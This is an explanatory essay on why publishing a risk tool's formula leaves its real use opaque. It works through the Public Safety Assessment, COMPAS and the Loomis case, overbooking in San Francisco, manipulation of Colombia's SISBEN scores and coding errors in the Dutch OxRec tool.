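# Why a published formula still leaves the real use of a risk tool opaque

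## What a risk tool is and what publishing its formula reveals

A risk tool uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some event is, in order to inform a decision. In the United States, probation and parole departments were the first to use these tools, to decide how to supervise and treat people. Judges now also consult them when deciding on pretrial release and sentences. The event is usually a new arrest or a missed court date. A tool's formula consists of a list of factors, a weight for each factor and a rule for combining them. Many formulas use only addition. The number the formula produces is the score.

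Some risk tools have public formulas. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment*, a web page about the tool that judges there use before trial, links to a guide for calculating scores by hand and a spreadsheet that calculates them. Anyone who knows a defendant's record can therefore work out the scores. The page also has a separate heading for each county's decision-making framework, the local rules that attach a recommendation to the scores. A defendant who knows their scores may still not know what will happen at the hearing, because counties may attach different recommendations to the same scores and the judge may disagree with the recommendation.

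### Six steps from a person to a decision

It helps to split the path from a person's life to an official's order into six steps, and to give each a letter.

| Step | Notation | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | w | What is true of the person |
| 2. Recorded input | x = R(w) | Police and court records, and the staff who read them |
| 3. Score | s = f(x) | **The formula** |
| 4. Category | c = T(s) | Thresholds that divide the scores into labels such as low or high risk |
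| 5. Recommendation | r = L(c) | Local rules |
| 6. Decision | d = J(r, e) | A judge or other official, who also weighs other evidence, e |

The decision is d = J(L(T(f(R(w)))), e). A government that publishes its formula publishes only f. Changing R, T, L or J can change the outcome even if f stays the same, and a reader cannot work out any of these functions from f alone.

The steps are less separate in practice. Local rules often use the scores directly and skip the labels, and a developer may publish a threshold along with the formula. The distinction between the first two steps is still real, and it is the easiest to overlook. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to use only administrative records and to ignore anything the person reports in an interview. If staff cannot tell from an out-of-state record whether a charge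 is still open, they leave it out, so a person can have an open charge that is missing from the input.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The rest of this discussion uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) most often as its example, because the PSA's formula is short and entirely public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed it for adults who have been arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and more than a hundred counties and cities elsewhere.

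The tool predicts three outcomes. Failure to appear means that a person misses a pretrial hearing and the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons, and a new violent criminal arrest is any such arrest for a violent offence. The last two outcomes do not include crimes that never lead to an arrest.

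These predictions use nine factors, two of which have a sub-factor. The points below come from the four-page *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. Answers not listed in the table add no points.

| Factor and answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at current arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
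| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two | – | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: three or more | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years: one | 2 | 1 | – |
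| Missed court dates in past two years: two or more | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second rule converts the first two totals to a scale from 1 to 6, where a lower number means a better chance of success.

| Scaled score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points |
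|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

The third total gives a yes-or-no result: four or more points raise a violence flag. This is the sheet's only threshold of the kind that belongs to step 4.

Police arrest a hypothetical 30-year-old man for a non-violent offence while an earlier charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and one felony conviction, both non-violent. He has never missed a court date or served a sentence in jail or prison.

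For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for having a prior conviction, for a total of 2 points and a scaled score of 3. His two convictions count only once here because the factor is whether he has any prior conviction. For new arrest, he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the felony, for a total of 5 points and a scaled score of 4. For new violent arrest, he gets 1 point each for the pending charge and the prior conviction, so he has 2 points and no flag.

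A reader of the published formula can see what affects this man's scores. The pending charge matters more than anything else on his record, and without it he would score 2 on both scales. Further non-violent felony convictions would add nothing. The seriousness of the new charge doesn't affect either scaled score, so shoplifting and a large fraud are scored the same. But if police had booked him for a violent offence, his third total would have risen from 2 to 4, enough to trigger the flag. This is one reason overbooking (booking people on heavier charges than the case later supports) matters to anyone who reads these scores.

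Users are also not allowed to change the formula. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids them to alter the factors, points or scaling, or to merge the three results into one. It requires assessors to use an automated system and "strictly prohibits" official scoring by hand, though members of the public can still check a result that way. The release conditions matrix, a local table that assigns recommended conditions to each combination of scores, appears there only under best practices. In the notation above, f is the same in every county that follows the rules, while each county writes its own L.

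### Judging whether a score predicts well

Debates about risk tools turn on four statistical terms.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool gives each of a thousand people a 30 per cent chance of arrest and about three hundred are arrested, it is well calibrated at that level. The PSA's points sheet does not give a percentage for a score of 3 or 4, so a reader who wants one has to look for a study of outcomes.

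A false positive is a person the tool marks as high risk who does not go on to have the event. A false negative is a person it marks as low risk who does have the event. Neither error can occur until someone chooses a threshold, and raising that threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of a tool's predicted probabilities could ruin its calibration without changing its AUC. Local studies usually report AUC. For example, *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a validation study from South Dakota, gives AUCs for the failure-to-appear and new-arrest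 scales and also models both outcomes by race and by gender.

### COMPAS and the demand for publication

Much of the call for public formulas is a response to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by the company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Staff fill in a questionnaire using a person's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns risk scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe regards the formula's weights as a trade secret.

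The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man charged as the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three risk scales, along with a warning against using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison. The trial judge still cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, and imposed terms totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

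Loomis argued that due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a score when the company kept its calculation secret. The court agreed that defendants have this right and that he could not examine the calculation. It rejected his challenge because he had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that it listed, and could point to other evidence that the scores were wrong. Judges may therefore consider COMPAS as long as the score is not the determinative factor, and presentence reports must carry written cautions. One caution is that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold the weights. Another, at the time, was that nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population.

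The ruling rests on the assumption that a defendant who can correct the inputs has most of what a challenge requires. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole, is evidence against this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form after the refusal. He could not get the outcome changed, because without the formula he could not show that the error had affected his score. With the PSA's points sheet, a defendant could show this by adding up two short columns.

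The secrecy became a national issue because of race. Seven weeks before the Loomis ruling, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against Black people. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, Black defendants were more often false positives and white defendants more often false negatives. Northpointe disputed the charge using a different definition of fairness, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

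Rudin and colleagues took a third position, that the two sides were arguing over a formula neither could show. ProPublica had assumed that the score changes linearly with age, as an equation in Northpointe's own guide for practitioners suggested. To test this, Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, since people with no criminal history tend to have the lowest scores. If the formula were linear, these scores would fall at a constant rate. Instead, the lowest general scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted this age curve from the scores, adding race to their models hardly improved the prediction of the remainder.

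Their conclusion that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, beyond age and criminal history, is less well supported than the bent line. They had none of the twelve questionnaire items on work and education and none of the ten on substance abuse, and they complained that only the company could confirm their reconstruction. The number of inputs was also disputed. Critics described a model with 137 variables, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this a serious error because most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) counts at most 26 inputs for the violence score.

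The company responded that the equation in its guide was informal. Rudin and colleagues replied that practitioners and reporters could hardly be blamed for taking it literally. The company also said that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. That may well be true, but an agency's access does not give the same access to the person whose liberty is at stake.

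The further argument that secrecy has no benefit gave the demand for publication its force. Rudin and colleagues cite a series of studies, on several data sets including Broward County's, in which models simple enough to memorise predict reoffending as well as complicated ones do. One such model predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using it, but point out that a reader can see at once what is objectionable in it. Rudin co-wrote most of the studies, though a comparison by Tollenaar and van der Heijden is independent. Matching the complicated models also doesn't make a simple model accurate, since both may predict poorly. Another objection to publication is that companies will not develop tools they cannot protect. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics have always been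 willing to do this work, and the PSA, which a philanthropy funded, suggests that they are right, at least about criminal justice.

A public formula still doesn't prevent errors. Rudin and colleagues themselves mention a case in California where someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent tool. A court then released the defendant, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

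### Four things that go by the name of transparency

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for four different achievements.

Publishing the model means making f available to everyone. The PSA's developer has done this, but Northpointe had not at the time of the Loomis ruling.

Explaining one result means telling a person what produced their score. The PSA's rules require every assessment report to show the answers on all nine factors next to the scores. Loomis got a partial explanation, which showed his answers but not their weights. An explanation can also mislead, as when researchers fit a simple model to the outputs of a secret one and present it as an account of the original. In Rudin and colleagues' view, ProPublica's analysis made this mistake.

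Reproducing a result is a stricter test, because an outsider needs both the formula and the recorded input to run the calculation and get the same number. Rodríguez could not do this because he had only the input. A citizen who has the PSA's points sheet but no access to a defendant's file cannot confirm the score either.

Knowing how the tool is used means knowing everything from step 4 onwards, and also which tool officials chose. In Broward County, according to Rudin and colleagues, officials made pretrial release decisions with the COMPAS score meant for parole. Publishing the formulas for both the parole and pretrial scores would not have revealed this. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, replying to Rudin and colleagues, argued that other kinds of transparency can do more than a simple model to expose unfairness, citing a study that used very basic statistics to reveal bias in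 a health-care algorithm. Rudin and colleagues answered that a readable model has other uses, such as catching typing errors and letting a judge weigh outside information on the same scale. Both claims seem right, and they concern different steps of the chain.

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green goes further and contends that these tools fail to deliver objectivity at all, because their use creates "numerous sites of discretion". Those sites exist whether or not Green is right that the tools are a poor instrument of reform. The *PSA Scoring App*, which requires a login, automates the tool for subscribing jurisdictions. It calculates the scores from a person's answers, applies the jurisdiction's own matrix and prints a report with a presumptive release level. Anyone can check that the invented defendant's report should show a 3, a 4 and no flag, but the release level depends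 on which county is using the app.

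## How the data recorded about a person change the score

The hypothetical 30-year-old's scores of 3 and 4 are right only if staff entered the right answers about him. Those answers come from R, the step from the facts of a person's life to the recorded input, and R can vary even when every weight in the formula stays fixed. Staff make mistakes. Counties choose different definitions, so two careful assessors can record the same history differently. People who know how a tool works may also record things in a way meant to influence the score. These problems need separate treatment, since correcting typing errors doesn't help a man whose county counts his guilty plea in a way that raises his score.

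### Mistakes

Suppose the man's pending charge is an error. Perhaps the only open matter was a warrant he first learned of when officers served it on him in jail. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research instructs assessors not to count such a warrant. Deleting the entry changes his results as follows.

| | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pending charge | 2 points, score 3 | 5 points, score 4 | 2 points, no flag |
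| Without it | 1 point, score 2 | 2 points, score 2 | 1 point, no flag |

One wrong entry raised a defendant's failure-to-appear score by one level and his new-arrest score by two. Other errors, such as a stranger's non-violent felony conviction on his record, would not have changed either score.

The PSA's compulsory software prevents arithmetic errors, but it does not prevent wrong answers and can introduce new ones. Many systems fill in the factors automatically from other databases, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that a faulty connection can lead to incorrect factor scores and "potentially harmful pretrial release decisions". Such a fault could affect everyone whose record passes through the connection until somebody notices.

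Mistakes in the recorded data are hard to prove. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described Glenn Rodríguez's case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had served 26 years for his part, at age 16, in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had not had a disciplinary infraction for a decade. The evaluator who completed the COMPAS form had answered yes to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

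Rodríguez could see his own answers, and other prisoners let him see theirs. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This showed that the answer could greatly change a score, but Rodríguez still couldn't see the weights or calculate his own corrected score, and the effect of one answer may depend on the others.

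Rudin and colleagues' shorter account, in which he could not show that the error affected his score, therefore needs some qualification. He did persuade a rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to him that September that the answer should be changed before his next hearing. Nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time it granted him parole.

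Publishing the weights would have made Rodríguez's investigation unnecessary, but it would not have made anyone rescore him or settled what counts as "notable" in question 19. He had seen forms on which evaluators answered no for men who had been violent within the past two years. New York's version of COMPAS already takes the official disciplinary record as a separate input, so question 19 adds an evaluator's opinion to that record.

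### Choices of definition

The PSA has no question as vague as that one, but its definitions still allow different answers. Suppose the hypothetical man's earlier charge is real, and he has pleaded guilty and is awaiting sentencing. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's scoring manual, the right entry depends on when his jurisdiction considers a case to be over. If a case ends at sentencing, he has a pending charge and scores 3 and 4. If it ends at the plea, he has a third non-violent conviction, which adds no points, and he scores 2 and 2. The gap is the same as in the table above, but here it doesn't come from a mistake.

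Definitions also change over time. In 2016 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, as Arnold Ventures was then called, gave points for a pending charge "at the time of the offense". Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* now has "at the time of the arrest". The weight stayed the same, since NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a points sheet from an association of criminal defence lawyers, has the older wording and the same three points for new arrest. The change could matter if police charged a woman with one offence in April and arrested her in May for another that she allegedly committed in March. She had a pending charge at the time of the arrest but not at the time of the alleged offence. Assessors might still disagree about her, because a note in the scoring manual describes people who allegedly offended while already on release for the earlier charge, and she was not on release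 for it in March.

Common written rules are better than each assessor's intuition, but some of the manual's rules would surprise a reader who had seen only the points sheet. A person with two open cases who misses one morning in front of one judge has two failures to appear, worth four points on that scale instead of two, so the entry "two or more missed court dates" can mean a single missed morning. A missed hearing still counts if the person says they were in hospital, although staff can mention this to the judge. A 20-day jail sentence served at weekends counts as a prior sentence to incarceration, but two ten-day sentences imposed on the same day do not.

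What counts as violent depends partly on the jurisdiction. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) has a placeholder for each state's own list of violent offences. Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that San Francisco's list includes misdemeanor battery, which California's penal code does not class as violent. The list determines which of a person's past convictions earn the extra points for violence.

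### Charges that never lead to a conviction

The choice with the best evidence about its effects is to use the charges that police record at booking. San Francisco uses these charges because prosecutors take about 48 hours to decide what to charge, while staff aim to produce the PSA report within 24 hours, and waiting would keep everyone in jail longer. But police have wide discretion over booking charges, and almost nobody reviews them before the tool's recommendation reaches a judge.

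Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how much this matters. They used assessments from San Francisco's PSA pilot, which ran from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The city's public defender, for whom Boudin worked, had saved clients' assessments as scanned images. The researchers had these transcribed, removed duplicates and incomplete records, and matched the rest to court files listing the outcome of every charge, which left 1,916 assessments.

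They then wrote code that followed the city's rules. Its final recommendation matched the one on the original form in 97.4 per cent of cases. Nearly all the disagreements were in one cell of the local matrix, where staff had to make further judgements and seem to have made them differently. The researchers ran the code twice on each case, once with all the booking charges and once with only the charges that ended in a conviction. They report results for the 88 per cent of cases in which every charge had been settled.

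Since a booking charge cannot affect either scaled score, it could change San Francisco's recommendation only by three other routes:

- **The violence flag.** A violent charge adds points to the violence total. This is the only route through the PSA's formula.
- **Exclusion.** Certain charges, such as robbery, carjacking and felony domestic violence, led automatically to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest of four levels. So did any violent charge combined with a violence flag.
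- **A bump-up.** Certain other charges, such as arson and misdemeanor domestic violence, raised the recommendation by one level. So did a violence flag combined with a non-violent charge.

All three became much rarer when the researchers removed the charges that had not led to a conviction.

| | All booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Bump-ups | 23.7% | 9.1% |
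| Violence flags | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommended level, from 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 27.4 per cent of cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges alone would have. Exclusions based only on unproven charges were more common among Black defendants (24.5 per cent) than among others (18.1 per cent), yet the share with a stricter final recommendation was almost identical, at 27.2 and 27.5 per cent respectively. This is because more Black defendants were already at or near the top level without the charge, so their recommendations had little or no room to rise. Lum and colleagues point out that the same booking practices might produce a racial gap in recommendations in a county with a more lenient matrix. A judge who reads the exclusion or the flag on the report may also react to it separately from the recommendation.

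A dropped charge may still carry information about risk, because witnesses withdraw and some people who are acquitted did what the police alleged. This objection has some force for the violence flag. According to Skog and Lacoe, the PSA's developers tested hundreds of factors on data from about 750,000 cases and kept those that predicted best. If they measured violent charges at booking, as the scoring manual implies, then the factor's points reflect how well it predicted with unproven charges included.

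The objection is much weaker for exclusions and bump-ups. Local officials drew up those lists as policy, and Lum and colleagues note that the listed charges do not necessarily go with a higher risk of bad outcomes. A proper test would follow released people whose serious charges had collapsed and compare them with people who had the same scores and no such charges. Lum and colleagues did not study later arrests, so their 27 per cent measures how often unproven charges changed the advice, not how often the changed advice was a poor prediction. Even if an unproven allegation did predict something, a court might refuse to restrict someone's liberty on that basis.

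The figure could also be too high, because the researchers treated charges as unproven when a defendant pleaded guilty in a different case as part of a joint deal. Leaving out such cases lowered the numbers, although the general result held. The figure could instead be too low, because heavy booking charges can become the starting point for plea bargaining and people in detention are more likely to plead guilty, so some inflated charges will have ended in convictions. The calculation also omits earlier pending charges, because the researchers held the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores fixed. Stanford Law School (2019) notes in a fact sheet on the PSA that those charges may never lead to a conviction either. If a prosecutor later drops the hypothetical man's earlier case, he will still have had the higher scores in the meantime.

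### Recording that responds to the tool

Officers can overbook people without knowing about the PSA. Police overcharged people long before it existed, and Lum and colleagues had no data that could separate that habit from overbooking in response to the PSA. They point out that an officer who wanted someone detained could, in an ambiguous case, choose the charge that triggers an exclusion. They suggest tracking the ratio of more serious to less serious versions of similar charges over time, since a rise might indicate that officers are doing this.

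Much stronger evidence of such behaviour comes from Colombia, where the score measures poverty and a low score brings benefits. SISBEN, the country's system for selecting beneficiaries of social programmes, began in 1994. Municipal staff interviewed households about their housing, schooling, income and possessions, and software turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality processed its own interviews.

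In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) examined the records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the distribution of scores had been smooth across the eligibility threshold of 47. From 1998, many families scored at or just under the threshold and far fewer just above it. The estimated drop at the threshold was at most 0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in each year from 1994 to 1997, but it was 0.87 in 1998 and reached 1.68 in 2001.

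The economists roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to household surveys. Those surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no sharp drop at 47 in 1993, 1997 or 2003, so a recession in 1999 is unlikely to explain the drop in the recorded scores.

The cheats mostly changed the recorded answers and left the formula alone. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, nearly all the results matched, apart from one component in which some municipalities seem to have entered the wrong minimum wage. The recalculated scores showed the same sharp drop in the number of people at the threshold, so the manipulation was in the answers. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods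 on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, with identical schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them fell below the threshold.

Colombia's government responded in 2003 by introducing a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Lopez (2020) reports in *Experimenting with Poverty* that when a researcher asked about the formula for a later version, the planning department refused to disclose it, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their data. The formula was still confidential in August 2025, according to Fundación Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital rights group.

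The episode shows that knowing a formula can make cheating easier, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. It is weaker evidence that publishing a formula invites manipulation, because the people who learned this one in 1997 were officials. They controlled the data and could win votes by handing out eligibility, and the repeated answers under a single supervisor suggest that the cheating was organised from inside the municipalities. Consistent with this, the cliff was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, and somewhat smaller where more newspapers and community organisations watched over local government. These correlations are modest, and the one with elections comes from only 132 observations.

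Residents cheated too, according to stories of families who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals still manipulated their data in the second round of SISBEN, after the government had stopped disclosing the formula. Lopez describes how the planning department later compared its records with pension and health databases and marked 653,000 cases for verification because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Some of these will have been innocent errors, but this kind of check tests the answers directly and does not depend on hiding the formula.

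Keeping a formula secret also makes problems with the recorded data harder to detect. Without the formula, Camacho and Conover could not have recalculated the scores and shown that the answers had been altered. Lum and colleagues likewise needed the PSA's published rules to rescore San Francisco's cases.

Publishing the formula is even less risky for a tool like the PSA, which uses no interview answers. A defendant who reads the points sheet cannot hide a conviction the way a family can hide a television. The people who create the records are best placed to manipulate the score, and they can learn how the tool behaves by working with it.

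### Making the inputs visible

An outsider who wants to judge the inputs first needs a data dictionary, which defines every input and gives its source. The PSA's scoring manual is close to one, but it is a template with a blank line under most factors for the local source of the data. The outsider therefore needs the completed local copy, along with the list of violent offences, the point at which a case counts as over, and the date of every change.

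Even when a factor is clearly defined, a report that gives only a "yes" doesn't show which record the answer came from. On a worksheet from San Luis Obispo County (2021) in California, the assessor writes the data source, date, locality and case number beside each factor. A defence lawyer can use these details to look up the case behind a pending charge and check whether it is still open.

Error rates would show how often such answers are wrong. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires users to check scoring accuracy on an ongoing basis, and the organisation's implementation guide recommends a second review after six months and further reviews every six to twelve months. Under the guide, each jurisdiction decides whether to share the results beyond its own policy team. A good public measure would include, for each factor, the share of cases in which a second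 assessor working from the same records gives a different answer, and how many of those differences changed a score.

Having two assessors score the same person cannot catch an error in the records, because both will copy it. The person being scored may be the only one who knows that the court closed a case years ago. A defendant who gets the PSA report can at least see if one of its nine answers is wrong. Rodríguez even obtained a written admission that his answer should change, but he still faced the board with the old score. A right to correct an entry does little good unless someone has a duty to rescore the person before the next hearing and give the decision-maker the new result.

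## When the software does not compute the published formula

Rescoring a person corrects a mistake only if the software applies the published formula. A government can publish the formula f while its computers run a different function, g. The Dutch probation service unknowingly did this for about seven years with OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool).

The service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. It adopted OxRec in 2018, and in 2023 and 2024 its staff ran the tool about 43,500 times a year. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate judged the service transparent about its risk tools. Scientific journals had published the formulas, and every advisory report gave OxRec's percentage and risk category. The Inspectorate also found that OxRec had not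 produced a correct prediction since its introduction.

### The published calculation

OxRec's developers at the University of Oxford fitted their model to the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The original has fifteen factors, and the Dutch version uses thirteen of them, including age, sex, earlier violence, work, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. Each answer has a coefficient, a number that raises or lowers the person's total. On the scale for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

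Before adopting the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, applied it to 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 offenders who had not been detained. The Swedish model predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 59 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had reoffended, compared with 44 per cent of the Dutch prisoners and 28 per cent of the Dutch non-prisoners. The researchers therefore wrote separate formulas for the two Dutch groups, all with the same form:

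risk = 1 − S^exp(m × (k + B))

Here B is the sum of a person's coefficients, and k is a small constant that stands in for migration background. S sets the general level of risk for the group, and m shrinks the Swedish coefficients to fit the Dutch data. The values for any new offence within two years are as follows.

| Group | S | m | Risk when k + B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
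| Not detained | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

The last column is 1 − S because exp(0) is 1. The same total therefore means a risk almost 12 percentage points higher for someone who has been in prison. The 2019 article gives these formulas but refers to the developers' 2016 paper for most of the coefficients, so checking a result requires both.

### Three mistakes in the code

The inspectors compared the published calculation with the service's source code and design documents. They found three mistakes, and the version history showed that all three had been there since 2018.

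The worst error was that the programmers had swapped the two groups' formulas. People who had not been detained got the formula for prisoners, which made their estimates too high, and prisoners got the lower estimates meant for everyone else.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This error alone would have given them the wrong formula, but because the software had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, they got the right one.

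The table below shows how this affected three people who each have a total of zero. The last column gives each group's share of the 15,401 people in Fazel and colleagues' Dutch data, leaving out about 1 per cent whose length of detention is missing.

| | Correct risk | Risk after the two mistakes | Share of the Dutch data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | 43.9% | 55.5% | 41% |
| Detained under six months | 55.5% | 55.5% | 45% |
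| Detained six months or more | 55.5% | 43.9% | 13% |

In this example the first person moves from medium to high risk and the third from high to medium, because OxRec's high category for general reoffending starts at 50 per cent.

The third mistake was in the coefficient for drug misuse on the general scale. The published value is 0.571, but the code contained 0.512, so the estimates for drug users were too low. The effect was much smaller than that of the swap, because a difference of 0.059 in the total can change the final percentage by no more than about two points.

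### Choices made in adapting the tool

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also criticises how the developers and the service adapted OxRec for the Netherlands. The adaptations were deliberate, and several are in the published article.

Two of the original fifteen factors are missing. The service left out one of them, migration background, because the Dutch constitution forbids treating people differently by ethnicity. The formula instead gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the coefficient for migrants, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The coefficient on the general scale is −0.1275, so in the Swedish model a migration background slightly lowered the predicted risk. For a detained person with a risk of about 55 per cent, the change makes the estimate nearly three points higher than the original factor would if they are a migrant, and about one point lower if they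 are not.

The other missing factor is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data did not include it, so the calculation treats everyone as not having it, and staff cannot enter a diagnosis even when they know of one. The inspectors object that people with such an illness therefore get estimates that are too low.

Fazel and colleagues defended both omissions by arguing that setting a missing factor to one value for everybody adds a constant to every total, and that refitting S to the Dutch data absorbs this constant. That is correct for the group average, and their predictions matched the observed totals after the adjustment. But the adjustment doesn't correct the prediction for a person with psychosis, whose illness the original model would have counted. The Inspectorate's remedy was to re-estimate all the coefficients without the missing factors, since each coefficient depends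 on which other factors are in the model. The service could have done this in 2017, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

The definitions of eleven of the thirteen factors also changed. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after one's children. A coefficient estimated for paid work therefore also applies to volunteers and parents at home, and nobody knows how well it fits them.

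The people assessed also differed. The Swedish data covered only prisoners, while the Dutch service also uses the tool on suspects who have not yet been convicted. Even the non-prisoners studied by Fazel and colleagues all had at least one previous conviction. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden, which the inspectors class as reasonable, and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which they class as limited. The researchers thought the changed definitions might partly explain the drop and recommended more precise ones.

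These adaptations complicate the claim that OxRec was never right. The inspectors judged it against a version with all fifteen factors. Judged against the Dutch formula published in 2019, which already leaves out the same two factors, the software seems to have given correct results for one large group, people detained for less than six months who did not misuse drugs. For everyone else, the code departed even from the Dutch formula.

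### How many people got the wrong category

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors built a data set of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the correct Dutch formulas and all the factors, and once with a copy of the service's software, including its mistakes and two omissions. They then compared the resulting risk categories.

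| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct one | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

On the general scale, the software underestimated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by 4.9 points on average, and overestimated it in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors on the violent scale averaged about one point, because its formulas for the two groups are closer together.

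On the general scale, 21 per cent of the combinations of answers get a different category, but the share of people affected may differ because the calculation counts rare and common combinations equally. For example, three of the four possible answers for length of detention are six months or more, so most combinations describe people with long detentions, whose estimates the swap made too low. In Fazel and colleagues' data, only 13 per cent of people had detentions that long, while the non-detained, whose estimates the swap made too high, were 41 per cent.

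This casts doubt on the claim by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, in its press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that the risk was underestimated in most cases. If the people assessed since 2018 resemble those in the 2011–2012 data, the swap alone raised about three times as many general estimates as it lowered. The wrong drug coefficient and the missing mental illness factor lower the estimates for some people, but the drug error is too small to reverse the effect of the swap in most cases. The people assessed since 2018 may be different, though, since they include suspects.

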